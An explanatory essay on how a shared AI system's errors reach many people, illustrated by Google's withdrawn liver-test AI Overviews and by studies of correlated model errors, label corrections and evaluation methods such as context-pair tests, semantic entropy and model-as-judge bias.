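One mention of a goblin in a chatbot's answer is harmless, but the habit became a problem when the same model repeated it to many people. An error's reach is the number of people or decisions it affects, as distinct from the error rate, which is how often a system is wrong.

Suppose a million people ask a question that has two readings, and 30% of them mean the less common one. In one case, each person asks a different human reader, and the readers err independently 5% of the time. In the other, everyone asks one system that always gives the default reading.

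| | Independent readers | One system with a fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| Misled among the 700,000 who meant the common reading | 35,000 | 0 |
| Misled among the 300,000 who meant the rarer reading | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Total misled | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Still misled after a second opinion from the same kind of source | 2,500 | 300,000 |

If under 5% of the askers meant the rarer reading, the system would mislead fewer people than the independent readers would. At 2%, it would mislead 20,000, but all of them would be people who meant the rarer reading. Anyone in that group who asked ten questions that depended on the same missing detail would get ten wrong answers, while independent readers would give that person one wrong answer in twenty on average.

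The difference remains even if the two sources are equally accurate. If a million people ask a question that has the same right answer for everybody, and both the readers and the system are wrong 5% of the time, each source misleads 50,000 people per question on average. The number misled by the readers usually stays within about 450 of that average. The system misleads all million people on about one question in twenty and nobody on the rest. A second reader would correct 95% of the people the first one misled, but the system would repeat its answer if asked again.

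Real readers are less independent than this. The students who practised labelling SemCor often chose the same wrong sense, so the results for a real crowd would fall somewhere between the two columns.

### "Normal range" in a liver test

In January 2026, Google withdrew its AI Overview, a summary written by a language model and shown above the search results, for the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the Guardian had found that the answer ignored the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity and age. The label "normal range" is underspecified because it leaves out which people the range applies to.

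Suppose the upper limit for one liver enzyme is 50 for men and 35 for women, and the summary gives only 50. That limit is correct for men, but every woman with a result between 35 and 50 would wrongly think her result was normal.

The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, had noticed the problem in early 2025. It explains that many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so a falsely reassuring answer could lead them to skip a follow-up appointment. Vanessa Hebditch, its director of communications and policy, also told the Guardian that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, so the numbers in the summary might not belong to the test the reader had taken. She added that the summary left out a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Adding age and sex would not have fixed that omission.

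Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples, that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. Google and its critics could both be right, because a range that is accurate for the people it describes can be wrong for a reader outside that group.

Google removed the summaries for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Two days after the Guardian reported the removal, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both were gone. At first, the Guardian could still get summaries by searching for "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range". These disappeared within hours of its story, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), which cites tests by TechCrunch. Google still offered its AI Mode for the same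 searches. Later that month, the British Liver Trust warned that other wordings might still produce misleading summaries, but it gave no new examples.

The error arose when the system retrieved pages to answer a question, not necessarily in training. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes the summaries as written by a custom version of Google's Gemini model that draws on retrieved web pages. Google could therefore withdraw an answer without retraining the model. It is unclear from news reports whether the cited pages listed separate ranges for men and women, so either the summary dropped that context or the pages never included it.

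The reports also include no confirmed cases of harm and no figure for how many people saw the summaries, so the reach of this error is unknown.

A searcher's country can be missing context too. In November 2026, the same charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined other health organisations in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI health information. It complained, among other things, that AI answers can present information from other countries that is wrong for people in the UK.

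### How often Google's summaries match their sources

Google's summaries reach over two billion people, so even a rare error could affect many of them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in spring 2026. Google produced a summary for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

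| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
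| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. In the largest group, "omitted", the cited pages don't mention the claim. An unsupported claim can still be true; for example, AXS may well sell the tickets. The conflict over *Good Grief* might come from an ambiguous label, because a film can reach cinemas and streaming services in different years.

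The true rate is probably lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos, which many summaries cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. Even so, the median summary contained 12 claims, so a low error rate per claim can still affect many summaries. The researchers counted at least one claim as unsupported in 58% of the summaries.

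Health summaries had the highest rate of support, at 94.8%, but there were only 74 of them. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) found much weaker support in a larger sample of 3,474 medical summaries. Only about half of their 24,060 statements could be scored against a citation, and the study estimates that 56.7% of those had support, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. The methods may explain part of the gap, since Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, while the medical study checked each statement against the text cited for it. The two studies also used different searches.

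Neither measure of support would catch the liver error. If a page gives a range for men and the summary copies it accurately, the claim is supported even when the reader is a woman.

These percentages don't measure reach either, because a false claim that 500 people see counts the same as one that five million see. People may also be less likely to find the missing context after reading a summary. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

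### Whether a second model would catch the error

A person who doubts one system's answer can ask another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do so, comparing more than 350 of them, mostly with results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree when they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

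| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were picked at random | 33% | 13% |

When two HELM models are both wrong, somebody who compares their answers therefore gets no warning 60% of the time.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the HELM benchmark, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer an estimated 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from the same company agree only about two percentage points more often. Switching to a leading model from another company may therefore catch fewer errors than one would expect. Shared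 errors also weaken any test in which one model grades another.

Mistakes in the answer key could inflate these figures. If the key is wrong and two models give the true answer, the leaderboard records a shared error. Suppose the key marks two models wrong on the same 1,000 questions, but on 200 of these both gave the true answer. If they chose at random among three wrong answers on the other 800, they would agree on about 47% of the 1,000, instead of the 33% expected from chance alone. Mistakes in the key would also make accurate models look more alike, because false errors make up a larger share of the errors recorded for them.

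Kim and colleagues don't address this possibility, though they acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to the truth. For bad answer keys alone to explain the results, they would have to account for about 40% of the shared errors on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. That seems high to me, but a smaller share could still explain part of the excess.

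Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. If the answer key follows the rarer reading of a question, every model that assumes the usual reading gives the same answer and is marked wrong.

### Shared errors in hiring

Kim and colleagues also studied hiring, where a shared judgement can affect someone's livelihood. They had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job.

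If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model in the same way, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none.

Some of those rejections would be correct, because some résumés don't suit the job. Others could come from the instructions, which asked for a score for "fit". As with the hiring manager's "qualified", a model has to decide what "fit" means, and an applicant who suits a different meaning could miss out on every interview.

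Shared judgements also had advantages in a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the firms used one model. The same people received many of the offers and could choose among them, and the other firms then moved on to other applicants. The firms that used language models hired best with the latest ones. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this disadvantage.

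### How much agreement to expect

Two models can agree often without having influenced each other or learned from the same data, simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70%. A baseline that uses only these scores predicts that they will be right together or wrong together on 58% of the questions:

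0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

But if their mistakes are independent within each type of question, they will match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. The extra 12.5 points come entirely from the difference in difficulty between questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with difficulty included. ("Monoculture" is the researchers' term for models that agree too much.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* is correct on item *i* is

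*P*<sub>ij</sub> = Φ(*a*<sub>i</sub>*θ*<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated every answer choice as its own item, so the method could learn that a particular wrong answer was tempting. They then checked whether the models still erred together more than these probabilities predicted. The excess agreement mostly shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

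This adjustment can also hide real overlap, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, though those models probably share much of their design and training. If all of them got a question wrong, the adjustment treated it as hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, they began to find excess agreement among OpenAI's models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that they can't yet tell whether the models on HELM are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

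If two models give the same wrong answer, comparing them doesn't help a person seeking a second opinion, whatever made them agree. The cause matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. Training models on more varied data could help if shared data caused the agreement, but it would do little if almost everyone tends to get the question wrong in the same way.

### Why separate training may not help

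Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when models trained on the same dataset will all make an error on the same person. Suppose three banks' models each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If the banks train on separate data, the chance that all three reject her is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a dataset, it can be as high as 20%.

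Whether models trained on the same data repeat an error about an applicant depends on where the error comes from. If the data contain nobody like the applicant, every model lacks the same evidence, and retraining on those data won't help much. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. But if the error comes from randomness in training, such as a random starting point, another run on the same data may classify the applicant correctly.

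An ambiguous label is a harder case, because even training on separate data wouldn't make the errors independent. If three companies each train a program on their own invoices from the same, mostly day-first mix of senders, all three programs will read "04/05/2026" as 4 May. An American firm that consults all three gets the same wrong answer three times. Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases from their goal. They point out that if a single model is certain to be wrong, no procedure can make joint failure unlikely without more information. For the invoice, that information is the sender's address.

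This could also be one reason more accurate models share more errors, since models that learn the frequencies well should settle on the same defaults. But few exam questions are likely to be as ambiguous as the date, so this probably explains only a small part of the leaderboard results.

### Whether people pick up the models' errors

An error's reach also depends on whether people believe it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For *k* forecasters with an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

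*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the three models, this gives about 1.2. (Spiro reports 1.3.) A person who averages all three forecasts therefore gains little over using one.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If an event has a 70% chance and doesn't happen, two forecasters who correctly said 70% each have an error of 0.7. Even perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models really are more alike than people are, if the earlier research measured errors the same way.

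Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the Metaculus forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. Once he allowed for this, he found no clear influence from the models (*p* = 0.36).

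This result is only weak evidence that models don't mislead forecasters, though it limits claims that they do. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so had little reason to defer to them. Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, whereas a forecaster in February 2023 could have consulted only much earlier systems. An experienced forecaster who can see other people's estimates is also in a very different position from a patient reading about a liver test.

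The models' errors may have come from people. Like the models, human forecasters before ChatGPT overestimated the chance of "yes" most on technology questions. Across five subjects, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.87. With so few subjects, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that models learn the defaults of the people who wrote their training data.

### Correcting a shared error

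The owner of a shared system can correct an error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for 50,000 separate misunderstandings. A shared error is also easier to find, because anyone can type in the same question and check the answer, as the Guardian did.

How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices. If 10,000 people a day ask the ambiguous question from the start of this section, the system with a fixed default misleads 3,000 of them and the independent readers mislead 500. If the company corrects the system after 30 days, it will have misled 90,000 people. The readers would reach that total after 180 days and go on making mistakes. If the correction takes a year, the system will have misled about 1.1 million people, a total the readers would take six years to reach. Google removed the liver summaries roughly a year after the charity first noticed the problem.

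An error may take longer to correct when only a minority of users needs the other reading of a label, since most users get a correct answer and have nothing to report. Copies of the wrong answer can also remain after the correction, and some may enter the training data of later models.

The correction also has to supply the missing context. If the company switched the default to the rarer reading, it would mislead 7,000 people a day instead of 3,000. Withdrawing the answer avoids this, but it takes a correct answer away from 7,000 people, and someone has to find every wording of the question that produces the answer. Listing the ranges for each group in the summary, or asking for the reader's age and sex, could address that part of the liver error for every wording at once.

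## Which evaluations can detect these errors

Developers usually test a model by counting how many of its answers match the gold labels. If the labels contain a systematic error that the model has learned, the test counts each repetition of it as correct.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the right label for 100 of them depends on context that the annotators never saw. They labeled all 100 using the default reading, but 40 needed the other one. Three models are tested, and only the second and third receive the missing context.

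| Model | Answers that match the labels | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the default reading | 1,000 | 960 |
| Reads every item correctly | 960 | 1,000 |
| Reads the 100 items correctly but slips on 20 others | 940 | 980 |

The third model makes half as many mistakes as the first, yet it scores 60 marks lower. A bigger test built in the same way would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A developer who tuned models to raise this score would teach them to ignore the context.

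### Scoring the same answers against better labels

Something similar happened with word senses. Philippov and colleagues retrained old systems on repaired labels. They also scored a fixed set of answers to 4,861 test items three times, using the original labels, then the labels that Maru and colleagues had corrected, then those labels after three lexicographers made further corrections.

| System | Original labels | First correction | Second correction |
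|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| First sense every time | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

SANDWiCH, a system built for this task, came first on the original labels but finished about ten points behind the three large language models when the same answers were scored against the final labels. It may have learned some of the labelling habits that the corrections removed, though the scores alone can't prove it.

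The second correction changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. For BEM the counts were 95 and 79, so its score hardly changed. Those 79 answers had been marked right because they matched labels that the experts rejected, like the 40 wrong defaults in the example.

Image classification shows the same pattern. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a fresh annotation of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which found about 12% of the labels wrong. It reports that general-purpose models that handle both text and images scored 5 to 6% higher with the new labels, while supervised image classifiers gained at most 1.2%. A classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels has had more chance to learn their errors, which would explain the smaller gain.

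Correcting annotations can also lower a score. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 agents that turn questions into database queries. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve agents scored higher, four scored lower, and the ranking changed considerably.

### Labels that the experts never checked

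The 190 to 5 result for GPT-5.5 is partly due to how Philippov and colleagues chose items for review. Of the test's 4,917 items, the three lexicographers saw only the 363 where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. They changed 211 labels, and 56 items dropped out because the lexicographers could not agree on an answer or found none that fitted.

GPT-5.5, then, already disagreed with the old label on nearly all of the 211 corrected items, so it could not lose marks on those when the labels changed. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test because Anthropic released it after the selection. It gained 177 correct answers and lost 17. The improvement is therefore not limited to GPT-5.5, although large language models are similar enough that Claude probably benefited from the selection too.

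Experts did not review an item if GPT-5.5's answer matched its label. If GPT-5.5 had taken the default reading on the 40 mislabelled items in the opening example, nobody would have checked them. Requiring five dissenting versions instead of six would have added 59 items, and requiring only one would have produced a pool of 867. Even that pool contains only items on which at least one model's answer differed from the label.

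Philippov and colleagues had no random sample of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, so they checked those labels against five other families of models. All five disagreed with 16 of the labels (0.35%), and at least four disagreed with 51 (1.1%). This is only weak evidence that the remaining labels are correct, because the leading models agreed with one another much more than with the lexicographers. A human check of 300 random labels would be stronger evidence. If it found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%.

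The review screen also highlighted senses that an earlier annotator or an automated system had favoured. The lexicographers didn't know where each highlight came from, and they were warned in their instructions that the right answer might not be highlighted, but the highlights may still have influenced them.

People have relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set, so it can be used to measure what this kind of selection misses. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that the label was wrong for 28% of the images that one standard classifier got wrong, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels.

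Classifier failure is therefore a good guide to where wrong labels are. But the 66-classifier rule picks out only 1,892 images, and Guo's figures imply that these contain about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For the other four-fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the annotators. The one-classifier rule would catch about 63% of the wrong labels, but someone would have to check a quarter of the images.

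### Expert review with the context restored

Expert review works best when the experts see more of the text than the first annotators did, or read it more carefully. One test sentence in the lexicographers' review was "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The old label for "study" was the sense of an investigation. The next sentence mentions "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the sense of a written document. Someone who saw only the first sentence could reasonably have chosen either sense.

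Even full reviews of a dataset can disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo reports that ImageNet's two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. One found 11.1% of the labels wrong and the other 15.7%. The annotators had different tasks. In one relabelling they drew a box around every noticeable object and named it, while in the other they accepted or rejected names that models had proposed. A further 30% of the images show several labelled objects, so a single label doesn't show which object it refers to. Guo counts those labels as correct, but a model that names another object in the picture would be marked wrong.

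Using models instead of the experts to check labels saves money but misses errors. Guo had one person check a sample of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them. That person judged 10% of the labels wrong, while two models given the same task flagged only 4.0%.

Reviewers cannot restore context that nobody kept, such as the thread above the forum comment, but an expert can at least mark the item as undecidable.

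### Tests that change only the context

A tester can also check whether a model uses context by changing only the context. For the invoice program, the tester would submit "04/05/2026" twice, once with a London address and once with a Chicago address. A program that returns 4 May both times has ignored the address. The London invoice alone couldn't reveal this, because a program that always answers 4 May would also get it right.

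He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026), in *MWE-ECL*, built such pairs from 25 English expressions. Each prompt ended with a sentence like "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans", and the model had to choose between a revealed secret and beans on the floor. The opening of the prompt described either a team guarding plans for a product launch or a warehouse full of dried beans. Between the opening and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They gave each model three tasks:

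1. Interpret the sentence with the opening removed, which reveals the model's default.
2. Interpret it with the opening present.
3. Say which opening the prompt contained, which checks that the model can still find it.

The second task matters most where the default from the first task is wrong. On those items, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the opening 98.9% of the time but changed to the right reading only 80.6% of the time, often keeping its default despite having the deciding context. The other seven models corrected a larger share of their wrong defaults, up to 100%. Where the default was already right, all eight models kept it at least 97.7% of the time.

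An ordinary test would mostly miss DeepSeek's weakness. If 95% of the items followed the default reading, DeepSeek would score about 97% or higher. He et al. used equal numbers of items for the two readings, so a model that always followed its default would score 50% overall and 0% on the items where the default is wrong.

DeepSeek still showed a gap when one prompt asked for both the opening and the interpretation. It got every opening right but only 90 to 92% of the interpretations, so asking the questions separately was not the only cause. The researchers had switched off its extended reasoning and allowed it only a few tokens to answer, so it might do better in normal use. They also chose familiar idioms with strong defaults, which makes the test harder than everyday text.

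Paired tests can also measure how much context affects a model's interpretation of a word. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models a definition that conflicted with a word's usual meaning and asked them to translate sentences containing the word. The models used the supplied meaning 86% of the time when the sentence fitted it and 64% of the time when the sentence fitted the usual meaning. The 86% figure alone would overstate the effect of the sentence, which accounts for only the 22-percentage-point difference.

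In a smaller example, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) compared models' ratings of how technological the word "virus" was, with and without context. Adding context moved the most likely rating from 1 to 9 for models with 14 billion parameters, but did not change the scores from a model with 3 billion.

These tests don't need a large panel of annotators because the tester writes the context and so knows the answer. The two checkers in He and colleagues' study agreed with all the intended answers. However, somebody must first suspect which detail matters. A tester who never thought of American date formats would not write the Chicago invoice. The test must also pass the context through the system exactly as customers use it. If the company's software strips the address before the date reaches the model, a test of the model alone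 will give a different result from the one customers get.

### Scoring against the annotators' split

For labels without a single right answer, an evaluator can compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition that scored systems this way. One of its measures, the Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares:

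distance = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>|

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the model's probability for label *k*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> is the share of annotators who chose it. If annotators split 60/40 and the model predicts 100/0, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A model that predicts 60/40 has a distance of 0. Ordinary accuracy counts both models as correct, because both rank the majority's label first.

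One of the competition's four datasets contains 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. About five people per exchange judged whether the reply was ironic. The systems predicted what share of them would call it ironic and, in a second task, each person's answer.

| System | Distance from the split | Wrong about individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.422 | 28.9% |
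| Always the most frequent pattern or label | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| Random | 0.687 | 49.9% |

A distance of 0.422 means that the best entry's estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for a fixed guess. The improvement is small, but small panels limit how low the distance can go. If 60% of all readers would call a reply ironic, the share in a panel of five will often be 40% or 80%. A model that predicted the true 60% would still average a distance of 0.33 on such replies.

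Systems did much better on VariErr NLI, one of two datasets in which annotators explained their labels. The best entry there was wrong about individual annotators 12.4% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the fixed guess. The three leading systems all used the written explanations. Every annotator in the tests was also in the training data, so these scores don't measure how well a system would predict a new annotator's judgement.

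Distribution-based scoring detects false certainty about questions that divide people, but not errors that the annotators share. In the opening example, all the annotators gave the 100 items the default reading, so their split is 100/0 and the default model gets a perfect distance of 0. If four out of five people misread the forum comment as praise, a model gets the best score by giving praise a probability of 80%.

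### Splitting the results

An average can hide complete failure on a small group. In the opening example, the default model is right on 96% of all items but on none of the 40 that need the rarer reading. The word-sense systems had a milder version of this problem on words that needed a sense other than the first.

This split requires correct labels. Until someone corrects the 40 items, the test appears to contain no items with the rarer reading, so there is nothing to split. Dividing the items by the sender's country wouldn't help either if the answer key contains the same errors on American dates as the program's output.

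Splitting test results by a known characteristic, such as language, is easier because it needs no judgement about which reading is right. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested systems that send customers' messages to a billing, technical or "other" department. One multilingual system routed 77% of 322 messages in twelve languages correctly, but only 63% of the messages in Indian languages. Results for individual languages are less precise because each language has only about 27 messages. A system that routes 23 of 27 correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 68% and 94%.

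Khan and Kumar K S also split the errors by whether the label was in doubt. A second AI model labelled the 322 messages without seeing the existing labels, and disagreed with those labels on 9 messages. The best system, which they had trained further on this task, made 11 errors, only 2 of them on those 9 messages. A weaker system made 125 errors, of which disputed labels could explain at most 9. Most errors in this test therefore seem to come from the systems rather than the labels, which is a counterexample to the word-sense results.

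The best system still failed far more often on messages with disputed labels, missing 2 of 9 (22%) compared with 9 of the other 313 (3%). The dataset also contained less ambiguity than real mail would. AI models wrote all the messages and labels, and the researchers dropped about 9% of the candidates because the model that wrote the message assigned it to a different department on seeing the text again. Real customers do send messages that could reasonably go to either billing or technical support, such as one about a payment that failed during an outage.

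The check also missed errors that both labelling models made. If both chose the same wrong department, the label counted as undisputed, and a system that repeated the mistake was marked correct.

### Asking the same model again

Repeated sampling is cheap because it needs no labels at all. The usual method, called semantic entropy, groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

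entropy = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. An invoice program that sampled "4 May" 60% of the time and "5 April" 40% of the time would have an entropy of 0.673, which would warn the user. If a program trained on British invoices gave "4 May" a probability of 99%, all fifteen samples would be "4 May" in 86% of trials. The entropy in those trials would be 0, and a user who didn't know that the sender was American would have no reason to doubt the date.

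In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this difference on four language models and two sets of factual questions. They sampled fifteen answers to each question and separated errors that varied from errors that came back every time. They measured how often semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that repeated. The second result follows largely from the definition, since an answer that never varies has almost no entropy.

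*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the proportions may differ in current ones.

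Models trained on people's writing can confidently repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA tests for this with questions that people often answer wrongly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers, scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, while classifiers that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The models therefore held some information about which answers were wrong that sampling did not reveal.

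Letting a model reason before it answers can make its wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five tests with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

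This doesn't make reasoning harmful overall. With reasoning, the model got most of its eight attempts wrong on 14% of problems, down from 37% without it, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled under majority voting. But when the model does get a problem wrong, agreement among its samples is a less reliable sign of correctness.

### Asking another model

A second model can catch an error that is particular to the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement between models that Kim and colleagues measured, because their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right, and it counts only errors that the second model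 repeated consistently.

Tan and colleagues used the difference to build a better detector, which uses the internal activity of a second model as well as the first. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, it raised the detection score from 0.79 to 0.87.

Shared errors do more damage when one model grades others. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key for multiple-choice questions and compared the grades with the real ones. To see how the bias arises, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. The weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on all of the other 20. The stronger model is right on 78 of the 80 and on 12 of the other 20. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time.

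| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 60 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 12 | about 5 |
| Grade from the judge | 72 | about 83 |

The judge's mistakes reduce a real gap of 30 points between the models to a measured gap of 11. The weaker model gets credit for wrong answers that match the judge's, while some of the stronger model's correct answers are marked wrong because the judge is mistaken.

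Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, most of all models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. Most judges in practice read and assess an answer, and they might behave differently from a judge whose own choice serves as the answer key. But when a question is ambiguous, a judge that assumes the default reading is likely to accept answers that assume it too.

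Biased judging doesn't always change a ranking much. *KnowVis* (2026) had people correct a judge's errors on 50 images from five image generators, and no generator moved by more than one place. With so few images and models, this is only weak evidence, and a stable ranking can still hide errors that all the models share.

### Tracing an answer and watching the results

The methods described so far test whether an answer is wrong. Tracing the answer to its source can explain why, and sometimes reveals an error that the tests miss. Tracing is easiest when the system has just retrieved the source page. An engineer can open the document, find "in lakh" thirteen lines above the figure and see that the model never received those words. For the liver test, the engineer would also have to ask which people the range describes.

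An answer learned in training is harder to trace. The completion tests on "vegetative electron microscopy" showed which models reproduced the phrase, but not which page they learned it from. OpenAI had better evidence about the source of the goblins in its models' outputs, since it could compare the rewards for outputs with and without them. In the opening example, tracing the 100 labels would reveal the problem only if the dataset recorded what the annotators could see. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams often don't document such decisions.

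Monitoring checks outputs after release against facts that arrive later. Suppose the date program trained on British invoices handles 10,000 a month, of which 500 come from American suppliers. It misreads the dates on 36% of the American invoices, or 180, and the suppliers' payment reminders eventually show the correct dates. A report on all invoices would show an error rate of 1.8%, which a manager might accept, while a report by country would show 36% for American suppliers and zero for British ones.

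Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when a measure changes, so they may never detect a fixed default, which is wrong at the same rate from the first day. OpenAI could detect its models' mentions of goblins because they became more frequent and the word is rare and easy to search for. A wrong date is harder to detect because it looks like any other date. If no later fact contradicts the answer, detection depends on users who know enough to complain, as the British Liver Trust did.

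The last column of this table applies each method to the default model's 40 errors in the opening example.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Would it find the 40 errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Errors that the labels don't share | Errors that the labels share | No |
| Expert review | Wrong labels | Lost context, and items nobody selected | Yes, if experts see those items in context |
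| Changing only the context | Defaults that override the context | Readings the tester didn't think of | Yes, if the tester varies the right detail |
| Scoring against the annotators' split | False certainty about divisive items | Mistakes that all annotators made | No |
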